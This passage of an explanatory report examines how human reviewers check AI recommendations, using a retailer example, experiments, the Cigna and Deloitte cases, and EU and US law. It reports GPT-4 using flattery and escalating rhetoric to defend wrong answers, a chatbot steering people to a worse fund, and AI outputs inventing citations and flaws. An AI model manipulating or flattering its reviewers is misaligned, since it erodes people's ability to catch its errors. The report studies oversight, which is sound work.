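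When impractical plans are rare, experts can be right to demand more evidence before rejecting a plan. The retailer's expert, who catches 60% of impractical plans and wrongly rejects 15% of good ones, has the ideal threshold if 10% of plans are impractical and a miss costs about 5.4 times as much as a wrong rejection. If only 1% were impractical, at the same costs, an equally able expert with the ideal threshold would wrongly reject about 0.2% of good plans but catch only about 5% of impractical ones. The old threshold would then be ideal only if a miss cost about 60 times as much as a wrong rejection.

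So a reviewer who approves almost everything may be responding sensibly to an AI system that is almost always right. But the reviewer may apply this threshold to every plan out of habit. Missing a fault in a leaflet campaign might cost the retailer 5,000 dollars, while missing one in a plan for a new warehouse might cost millions. The warehouse plan calls for a much lower threshold, but the reviewer sees it in the same queue, with the same "approve" button.

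Giving up sooner is harder to defend, because reviewers can't apply any threshold to something they haven't looked at. In a 1993 experiment on what they called automation-induced "complacency", Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. They noticed failures well when monitoring the engines was their only task.

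The retailer's manager is more like someone with several tasks, because they have to fit reviews of AI plans between running campaigns and answering the director. But a plan differs from an image or an engine dial because its wording can remind a reviewer of a conflict. A buyer who negotiated the till contract may remember it on reading the word "tills", however rare such conflicts are. Rarity probably does more harm when finding the fault means opening another file, because a reviewer who expects no fault will skip that step.

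### When GPT-4 defended its answer

A reviewer who does question an AI system may get an argument in response. Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined the BCG consultants' conversations with GPT-4 about the clothing company's brands. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh's article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how GPT-4 responded when consultants asked for justification, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed.

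At first, GPT-4 added statistics and other support for its original answer. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Accounts of the study give different sample sizes, apparently because they count different groups. Walsh describes 72 consultants, who are those who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. In the original BCG experiment, 119 consultants had GPT-4 for the brand case and 125 had GPT-4 with a prompting overview, which makes 244. The number of prompts supports this reading, because 4,339 prompts would be about 18 each for 244 consultants but 60 each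 for 72, which is implausible for a task that took about half an hour.

If so, about 70% of the consultants using GPT-4 never challenged it in a way the researchers counted as validation. This may be a bigger problem than GPT-4's rhetoric for an organisation that relies on expert review. But some of these consultants may have checked its answer against the interviews without typing anything, which the conversation logs would not show.

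The replies also made checking take longer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes how GPT-4 gave consultants large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. If the retailer's manager asks whether the tills can run the loyalty programme and receives three pages on customer retention, the manager has more to read and still has no answer.

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, is unimpressed by the study. He considers GPT-4, which dates from 2023, outdated, along with the classification of its arguments, which goes back to ancient Greek rhetoric. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and says a student might equally defend their own approach against a professor's expert judgement. He thinks a language model told to validate its answer responds as people do, as its developers designed it to.

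He is right that the model's age matters. Developers can change how a model responds to disagreement, so GPT-4's behavior is weak evidence of how a model released in late 2026 would respond. His doubt about the correct answer is less convincing. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% chose the same brand. They could all have been wrong, but that much agreement is unlikely if the choice was a matter of taste.

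The comparison with a student points to a more serious gap, which is that the researchers chose a case on which GPT-4 was usually wrong. An AI system should defend its answer when it is right, so testing whether its defence misleads people would also require conversations about cases it got right. If it defends right and wrong answers equally hard, a reviewer can't use the strength of the defence to judge the answer. Nor can a reviewer learn anything from a concession if the model gives in to every objection, because it would also abandon a good plan. Classifying the replies also doesn't measure how much they changed the consultants' decisions.

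A newer experiment avoids the dispute over correct answers. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people online to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence. People paid to give the same kind of advice were significantly less persuasive than the chatbot.

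The participants were not reviewing plans for their own organisation, and the researchers had deliberately biased the chatbot. But the worse fund was worse whatever a participant's goals, so choosing it on the chatbot's advice was a clear mistake, like approving a plan that costs more than the budget.

### Explanations that replace checking

Companies often ask an AI system to explain its recommendations so that reviewers can judge them. As the MIT Solve experiment showed, explanations can increase agreement without improving decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of the explanation matters.

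Researchers recruited 320 people online and asked each to make 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, while others saw no explanation. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

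None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed GPT-4o more often when they saw explanations, and further analysis suggested that the increase was at least as large when its prediction was wrong as when it was right. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Neutral explanations had the clearest effect on agreement, although the researchers had expected more persuasive text to produce more of it. Agreement tapered off when the text was extremely persuasive, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off. People also took longer to decide when they read such text. A manager may therefore be more wary of a proposal that reads like an advertisement than of a calm, competent one.

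The participants were members of the public making quick guesses, with no private information about the students or earners. The researchers note that newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but they compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect very different results.

Explanations can still help people accept good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At those rates, explanations would reduce the retailer's wrong rejections from about 54 to 46 of its 180 good plans, and the reviewer would still catch about eight of the 20 impractical ones.

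One reason may be that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that recommends changes to nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice because of them. But eye tracking suggested that participants looked at the explanation at the expense of the shift plan they had to judge. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice.

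Nurse scheduling is unusually similar to the retailer's problem, because a schedule can be well argued and still impossible to staff. A reviewer might spot a conflict in the schedule itself, such as the same nurse being assigned a late shift and the early shift that follows. But the reviewer can't learn of the conflict from an explanation that leaves it out, however clear the rest is.

The opposite problem is that people don't read explanations that would help them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes two experiments by the economist Alex Chan. In one, an AI system had labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

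Participants' valuations of the explanation fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate, although this private information should have made the explanation more valuable. Anyone who knew about the certificate could discount the high-risk label if the AI system had based it on the gap, but the certificate might not matter if the label had another basis. Valuations rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided participants through this reasoning.

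The retailer's buyer could make the same mistake. A buyer who knows that the tills can't accept outside software may see no need to read why the AI system recommended the loyalty programme. But the explanation might show that the plan works just as well with paper cards, so the contract is no reason to reject it. It might also show that two other plans in the queue depend on the same tills.

### What a refusal costs the reviewer

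A reviewer can notice a fault and still approve the plan because objecting is unpleasant. Suppose rejecting a plan causes the marketing manager one unit of trouble, from writing the memo and arguing with the director, whether or not the objection is right. Nobody launches a rejected plan, so events seldom prove the manager correct. Approving it causes no trouble unless the plan fails, and then the blame causes *b* units. If *p* is the chance that the plan will fail, a manager who wants to avoid trouble rejects it only when *p* × *b* is greater than 1.

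If the blame is worth two units, the manager rejects only plans that are more than 50% likely to fail. In the earlier example, the company loses 90,000 dollars when an impractical plan goes ahead and 20,000 when a workable one doesn't, so it should reject any plan with more than an 18% chance of being impractical (20 divided by 110). The manager therefore approves every plan with a chance of failure between 18% and 50%, even though the company should reject them. If the manager can share the blame with the AI system and the director, *b* may fall below 1, and then the manager gains nothing by rejecting even a plan that is certain to fail.

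Too much blame can make the company lose many good plans. If the penalty for a failed plan were 20 units, the manager would reject every plan with more than a 5% chance of failure. This model also leaves out professional pride and concern for the company, which lead many people to object even when objecting doesn't benefit them.

An experiment on medical negligence gives some idea of how people assign blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. When the AI system had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the risk.

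If managers assign blame as the participants did, a reviewer is safest approving conventional advice. A loyalty programme is conventional, and so are many AI recommendations, because models tend to recommend fashionable strategies. But the participants imagined themselves as jurors, whereas a director has to work with the reviewer the next day. A director might forgive a failed launch more readily than a cancelled one, or the reverse.

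Pay can also discourage people from looking closely. In Chan's other experiment, participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that about 80% chose to see the AI system's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations when given the option.

Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more eager than others to see the scores but more likely to avoid explanations, especially after learning that these might involve race and gender. In a version that emphasised fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so they were apparently avoiding something uncomfortable and not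 just extra reading. A marketing manager whose bonus depends on a spring launch may likewise prefer not to ask the buyer about the tills. The effect might be weaker there, because a software contract is a less painful subject than discrimination.

McClune argues that organisations penalise the people whose job is to override AI systems. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often that happens, but it identifies a weakness in job descriptions that grant only the power to say no. A manager with formal authority to stop a launch has little real authority if they expect to be penalised for using it.

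### Cigna's denials and Deloitte's references

Two companies became well-known examples of weak human checks. Neither case involved an impractical recommendation, but both show how a human sign-off can come to involve less checking than outsiders assume.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software called PxDx to check whether each patient's test or procedure was on the company's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that colleagues signed denials in batches, without opening patients' files.

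Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the software let it approve correctly coded claims automatically. It also called the reporting biased and incomplete, described PxDx as simple sorting technology, and said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

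An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to read a medical file. This is strong evidence that doctors were not checking most denials individually, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. A rule that matches codes might be right nearly every time, just as an AI system's plans might be.

The case also differs from the loyalty programme because Cigna's doctors were approving refusals, which saved the company money and left patients to find any mistakes and appeal. The retailer's manager approves spending, so the retailer pays for any mistakes and has more reason to want them caught. Checking whether a code matches a policy is also a narrower task than judging whether an organisation can carry out a plan.

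Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a computer system that enforces the conditions of welfare payments. The department paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

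The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte said it had resolved the matter directly with the client. A corrected version of the report disclosed the use of a language model and stated that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations.

Anyone could have found these factual errors by looking up the references. An impractical recommendation can pass that check, because its references may all be real. The case shows that a large professional firm can deliver a report without basic checks that its reputation led the client to expect. If Deloitte was right that its recommendations still stood, the case doesn't show that the advice was bad.

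Rudge found the errors more the way a good reviewer of business plans would. The report attributed a book he had never heard of to one of his colleagues, on a subject outside her field. Like the buyer who remembers the till contract, he knew something that made an ordinary-looking sentence suspicious. Neither Deloitte nor the department had arranged for him to read the report.

### What European and American law require

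Lawmakers have begun to specify what a human reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting its output correctly, disregarding or reversing that output, and stopping the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

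The main high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

These duties address knowledge and authority more directly than workload. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may review in a day or sets the share of faults a reviewer must catch. The duties also don't apply to using AI to choose a marketing plan like the loyalty programme, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education. The retailer would have these duties if it used an AI system to rank job applicants.

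Colorado takes the opposite approach and asks a company to prove that its reviewer made a difference. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions in areas such as employment, education, lending, insurance and housing. The bill applies only to decisions about individuals, so it too leaves out the loyalty programme. It also excludes tools that people use only to summarise, organise or draft information for human review.

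The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter about recruitment. The rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation an AI system gives a person materially influenced the decision if the company looked at it before or during the decision.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies even to this manager, who can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. Relevant evidence includes an independent analysis of substantial information other than the AI output, and the time, authority and expertise to do it. A company can also point to a decision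 that was inconsistent with the output.

California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if the company uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Review that meets these conditions therefore takes the system outside California's rules, whereas in Colorado the company starts from the presumption that the system mattered to the decision.

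Business groups objected to Colorado's approach while the rules were still in draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to the standard in the law. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, that standard requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. A manager might see a score without being influenced by it.

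The objection is logically sound, but a reviewer's own account is a poor way to tell the two apart. In Anthropic's trial, few of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although it had clearly influenced them. A manager could sincerely deny that a score made any difference and be wrong. Colorado's presumption addresses this problem by relying on evidence of what the manager did.

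Its evidence list covers time and authority, but a company could satisfy parts of it without reviewing well. If occasional disagreement with the AI system helps to rebut the presumption, a company might encourage its managers to disagree now and then. Disagreements chosen at random would make the record look better while catching almost no faults. The rules don't require a catch rate, and the presumption only helps to decide whether the law covers a tool, not whether the decision was good.

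The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. But Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

Under the adopted rules, a rejected job applicant can also ask for a person to review the decision. The company must finish the review within 45 days and may not use AI to assist with it. The reviewer can't simply adopt the AI system's reasoning, but still needs enough time to read the application and permission to tell a hiring manager that the first decision was wrong.

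## Which changes to the review process help experts catch more

A company that gives its reviewers time and authority still has to decide how they should review. They could form a view before reading the AI system's advice, see only the doubtful plans, or work in pairs. Researchers have tested these arrangements, as well as AI critics and advice that argues both sides, but mostly on medical cases, factual claims and scientific papers. For business plans, listing assumptions and planting known faults are still mainly proposals. Unlike these methods, a pilot tests the plan itself.

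### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A manager who starts with a persuasive proposal for a loyalty programme may never ask what else the money could buy. One remedy is to make the manager commit to an answer before seeing the proposal. Psychologists call a step that prevents quick agreement in this way a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

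*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows the results for meals where the system was wrong.

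| Condition | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the system's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 48% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers on these meals, although people without AI still did much better. Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with the obstacles (57%) and without them (56%). This suggests that the obstacles made people slightly worse at accepting good advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off. Delaying the AI system's advice reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. At the retailer, judging first might therefore raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

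A trial published in November 2026 was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system was 96% accurate, then lowered its real accuracy after every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The others saw the advice first.

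Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer went against its advice, and participants caught 58% of its errors. Those who saw the advice first caught 65%, and those who judged before seeing it caught 52%. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked about changes.

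Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's does little to protect reviewers who then abandon their own. Among participants who judged first, initial answers did not become less accurate as the system got worse, so some must have given up a right answer for a wrong one. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the AI.

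The trial is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (a rough calculation gives p = 0.09). The recordings in that block also came with mismatched pictures, and real systems seldom fail so completely.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI system's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75%.

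Judging first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians spent 688 seconds on each case when they judged first and 631 when they did not. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. People may also dislike the extra step. Communications of the ACM reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the obstacles, and that those already inclined to reason things through benefited most.

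In the transcripts from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI system's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the physician's own diagnosis when the physician had entered one. A marketing manager who includes an opinion of the loyalty programme in the prompt may likewise get that opinion back and mistake it for confirmation.

In most of these experiments, people committed to a verdict. The retailer could instead ask the manager to list, before opening the proposal, the limits any customer programme must respect and the colleagues who would know of others. A list that includes the till contract should be harder to dismiss than a feeling that the plan is bad. This would take a few minutes per plan, but none of these studies tested it, and it fails if nobody writing the list knows about the contract.

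### Checking written limits with software

Suppose the AI system is given the 150,000-dollar budget and proposes a programme with 90,000 dollars for software and 50,000 for discounts. A spreadsheet passes the plan because the total is 140,000. But if the company's template also requires a figure for training, the system has to include two hours for each of 800 cashiers at 15 dollars an hour. That adds 24,000 dollars and brings the total to 164,000, so the software returns the plan before a manager reviews it.

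*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check for AI agents that pay to use tools, such as financial databases. Software predicts the agent's next steps and sends the plan back if they would cost more than the remaining budget. In one example, a query priced at 38 has a 35% chance of success, so the software budgets about 109 for it, roughly the price divided by the chance of success. The retailer's check could allow for failed attempts in the same way.

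The retailer should take costs from suppliers' quotes and past invoices where it can, instead of relying on the AI system's own estimates, because the check is unreliable if the figures are wrong.

Software cannot check a plan against a limit that nobody has entered. If the template doesn't ask whether the tills may connect to outside software, the loyalty programme passes. Once the buyer has objected, the company can add that question, and the software will immediately reject the next plan that breaches the contract. An expert still has to catch the problem the first time.

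Someone also has to maintain the rules. The till contract's restriction ends next year, and if nobody deletes the rule, the software will start rejecting workable plans. Any limit that people set too strictly has the same effect. Software can clearly check a plan against written limits, but the benefit depends on how many impractical plans break those limits, which no study has measured.

### Listing assumptions and arguing both sides

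The retailer could also ask the AI system what must be true for the programme to work. A useful answer would include these assumptions: the tills accept outside software, cashiers invite customers to join even when the queue is long, and members will spend more than they otherwise would. The marketing manager could send the first assumption to the buyer and the second to a shop manager. Each would need only a few minutes, and the buyer would see the relevant sentence without reviewing the whole plan.

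Related methods have helped people check other kinds of work. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users could more easily verify and correct a data analysis when it was split into editable steps and assumptions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that checks one legal requirement at a time in cases where a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People who used it caught most of its mistakes but followed some, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them.

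But legal requirements are written down, while a model's list of a plan's assumptions may leave out the one that matters. A list with twenty assumptions about customers and none about tills could even give the manager false confidence in the plan.

Another approach is to ask for the best case on each side, which the agent in Anthropic's trial seldom offered. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people recruited online to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and gave separate groups different kinds of help from an AI model.

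On the sentences the model was least sure about, people without help were right 71.3% of the time when the model's verdict was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Showing them the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the model was right but significantly reduced it when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing two opposing arguments did not significantly change accuracy in either case. The researchers think people may have ignored the arguments.

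People did best when they saw only the model's search results and quotations from sources, without its reasoning or verdict. They were right 79.3% of the time when the model was right and 64% when it was wrong. The retailer could copy this by giving the manager the supplier quotes, contracts and sales figures before the recommendation. The advantage may not last, because in a later round, when participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

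So a two-sided brief may keep a persuasive proposal from misleading the manager without helping the manager find the fault. It also doubles the reading. The case against the programme can't cite a contract the model has never seen, but a mention of possible trouble with the tills might remind the buyer of that contract.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Reviewers would have more time for each plan if they saw fewer of them. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that estimates each competition entry's chance of advancing and labels it "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only on the entries labeled "To Review". They rejected 59% to 73% of these entries, depending on the subject, and only 3% became semifinalists. MIT Solve may therefore let the tool reject more entries by itself.

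When MIT Solve audited 80 of the tool's automatic decisions, staff agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that staff would have failed. MIT Solve regards this as the safer mistake, because weak entries still face later rounds. The retailer has no later round, so an automatic pass would launch the programme.

Jain and colleagues tested having people review only the uncertain cases. Their AI model judged 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time. They gave people the 280 sentences the model was least confident about and took a majority vote, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the model's evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%.

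This method misses more than half of the model's mistakes. The model made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, so people never reviewed the other 125 or so.

Even so, the method could increase the net benefit. Suppose the AI system's uncertainty were equally informative about practicality. About 29 of the retailer's 200 recommendations would go to the expert, including about nine of the 20 impractical ones. With the same 60% catch rate and 15% false rejection rate, the expert would catch between five and six impractical plans instead of 12, but would wrongly reject three good ones instead of 27. At the costs in the earlier example, the net benefit would be about 418,000 dollars, compared with 340,000 when the expert reviews everything.

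That assumption is doubtful when the AI system hasn't been told about a constraint. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their model 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict. A system that was never given the till contract might recommend the loyalty programme all 50 times. Anthropic's agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, which shows that agreement between runs can reflect a fixed preference. To guard against this, the retailer could also have people review every plan that is expensive or affects contracts, tills or staffing, regardless of the system's confidence score.

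### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of impractical plans and work independently, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they catch 84%. But two managers from the same department probably overlook the same things because they know the same things. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the pair catches 68%.

A second reviewer also makes mistakes. The table covers two independent reviewers with the same error rates, using the earlier costs of $90,000 for a missed fault and $20,000 for a wrong rejection. The benefit excludes the cost of the reviews.

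| Rule | Impractical plans caught, of 20 | Good plans rejected, of 180 | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 12 | 27 | $540,000 |
| Either of two can reject | 16.8 | 50 | $513,000 |
| Both must reject | 7.2 | 4 | $567,000 |

Letting either reviewer reject a plan catches the most faults but leaves the retailer slightly worse off, even before it pays the second reviewer. The retailer would do better with a second reviewer who has different knowledge and narrower powers. Suppose the buyer reads the plans the marketing manager has approved and can reject one only by citing a contract it would breach. If four of the eight faults the manager missed are contract breaches, the buyer could prevent $360,000 in losses with hardly any wrong rejections.

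*Beyond AI advice* examines a different way to use a second person. Berger and colleagues reanalysed over 41,000 decisions in areas such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. In their method, a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

Using tie-breakers was more accurate than giving one person the AI system's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average, but it caught fewer of the system's mistakes. People who had first chosen the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the system's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Tie-breakers still improved overall accuracy because the AI systems were right in 77% of cases, and tie-breakers supported good advice much more often than people who had already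 disagreed with it.

If the same differences applied to the retailer's 200 recommendations, the method would prevent about 19 wrong rejections and miss two or three more impractical plans. At the earlier costs, the retailer would gain. However, if disagreements were as common as in the data, the second person would have to decide 22% to 49% of cases. The method also has a serious weakness when only one person knows the decisive fact, because a tie-breaker who has never heard of the till contract could outvote the buyer who signed it.

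### Using an AI critic

An AI critic is cheaper than a second manager and can read every plan. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws on a pooled list, while individual human reviews found 31%. That AI reviewer also invented at least 3.6% of the flaws it reported, and another invented at least 16.2%.

A scientific paper contains much of the evidence needed to criticise it, such as its methods and results. Similarly, a critic who knows the company's limits can see from a business plan that it leaves out training costs or assumes more warehouse space than the company has. But the plan does not contain the till contract, so an AI critic with the same files as the first AI system is likely to miss the fault involving that contract too.

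*FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which models were poor at finding flaws when asked for a general review, but better when asked specifically for errors. The retailer should therefore ask "Which costs are missing?" rather than "What do you think of this plan?" To reduce false alarms, it could add a second check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one GPT-5 reviewer looked for objective errors in published papers, and another checked each reported error and discarded the false ones.

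Several AI critics provide less protection than the same number of independent reviewers would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. The 84% figure for two independent reviewers is therefore too high for two AI systems with the same information.

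Managers also have to judge the critic's objections. In 53% of the entries that both MIT Solve's tool and its staff rejected, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong. At the retailer, a critic might correctly reject the loyalty programme but cite the size of the discounts as the reason. The manager would then reduce the discounts and approve a plan that still wouldn't work on the tills.

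### Planting known faults

None of these remedies measures how well the retailer's own reviewers do. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes adding known errors to the work reviewers see, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds beyond which the AI system must defer to a person. This is a commentator's proposal, but the radiologists who unknowingly read planted mammograms show that an organisation can run such a test during normal work.

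If the marketing manager reviews 24 plans a day and one of them is an unworkable one planted as a test, the test takes 20 minutes a day. After six months, the retailer would have about 120 results and could estimate a 60% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The retailer would also need to plant some plans known to be workable, perhaps adapted from past successes, to measure how often the manager wrongly rejects a good plan.

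Writing believable faults is harder than counting how many of them reviewers catch. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) used a language model to write business proposals for a test of AI systems acting as board members. Some proposals contained planted flaws, such as projected savings larger than the department's entire budget. The paper's instructions for checking the proposals treated a risky strategy as sound unless it had a specific factual, legal or logical flaw. The retailer could use the same rule to avoid penalising reviewers for a difference in taste.

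However, reviewers can spot a saving larger than the budget just by reading the plan. To test whether they catch unstated constraints, the retailer would need someone like the buyer to write a plan that breaches a real contract, without telling the reviewers about the breach. Someone would also have to withdraw each planted plan before anybody acted on it.

Planting faulty plans in the review queue might raise the catch rate as well as measure it, since people miss more faults when faults are rare. If 2% of the retailer's plans were impractical, adding one faulty plan a day would roughly triple the share of faulty plans in the queue. It is unknown whether this would make managers more alert to impractical plans.

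The results would also help someone other than the reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, because they can track results across many cases. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate correcting single outputs from watching for patterns over days or weeks. At the retailer, one manager might miss a rise in contract breaches that would be obvious to someone who saw every department's results.

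### Trying the plan on a small scale

A pilot can expose faults that nobody could find on paper. Suppose the loyalty programme has a 30% chance of failing, and would lose 90,000 dollars if it failed and earn 20,000 if it worked. Launching it everywhere would lose 13,000 dollars on average, so without a pilot the retailer should reject it. But if a pilot could show for certain whether the programme would work, the retailer would launch it only if the pilot succeeded, and would earn 14,000 dollars on average before paying for the pilot.

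Real pilots are less reliable. If this one stopped 80% of bad programmes but also 10% of good ones, the average gain would fall to 7,200 dollars. The pilot would be worth running only if it cost less than that, including any profit lost to the delay.

A pilot in two shops is also much better at testing whether staff can carry out a plan than whether the plan is profitable. A few hundred transactions in each shop would show whether cashiers ask customers to join when the queue is long. But if changes in sales typically differ between shops by 10 percentage points and the programme raises sales by 3%, the retailer would need roughly 175 shops with the programme and 175 without it to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

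The choice of shops can bias even the simpler test. If the director picks the shops with the two keenest managers and sends head-office staff to help, the cashiers may ask every customer during the test, then stop when the programme reaches the other shops. The test is fairer if the director chooses the shops at random and gives them only the support every shop would receive. Some problems will still appear only at full scale. For example, a warehouse may run out of space, or a rival may cut its prices in response.

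A pilot can also break a constraint itself. Connecting the loyalty software to the tills in even two shops would breach the supplier's contract, so the manager still needs to ask the buyer first. The retailer could then run the pilot with paper cards, which would test the cashiers without connecting the software to the tills.
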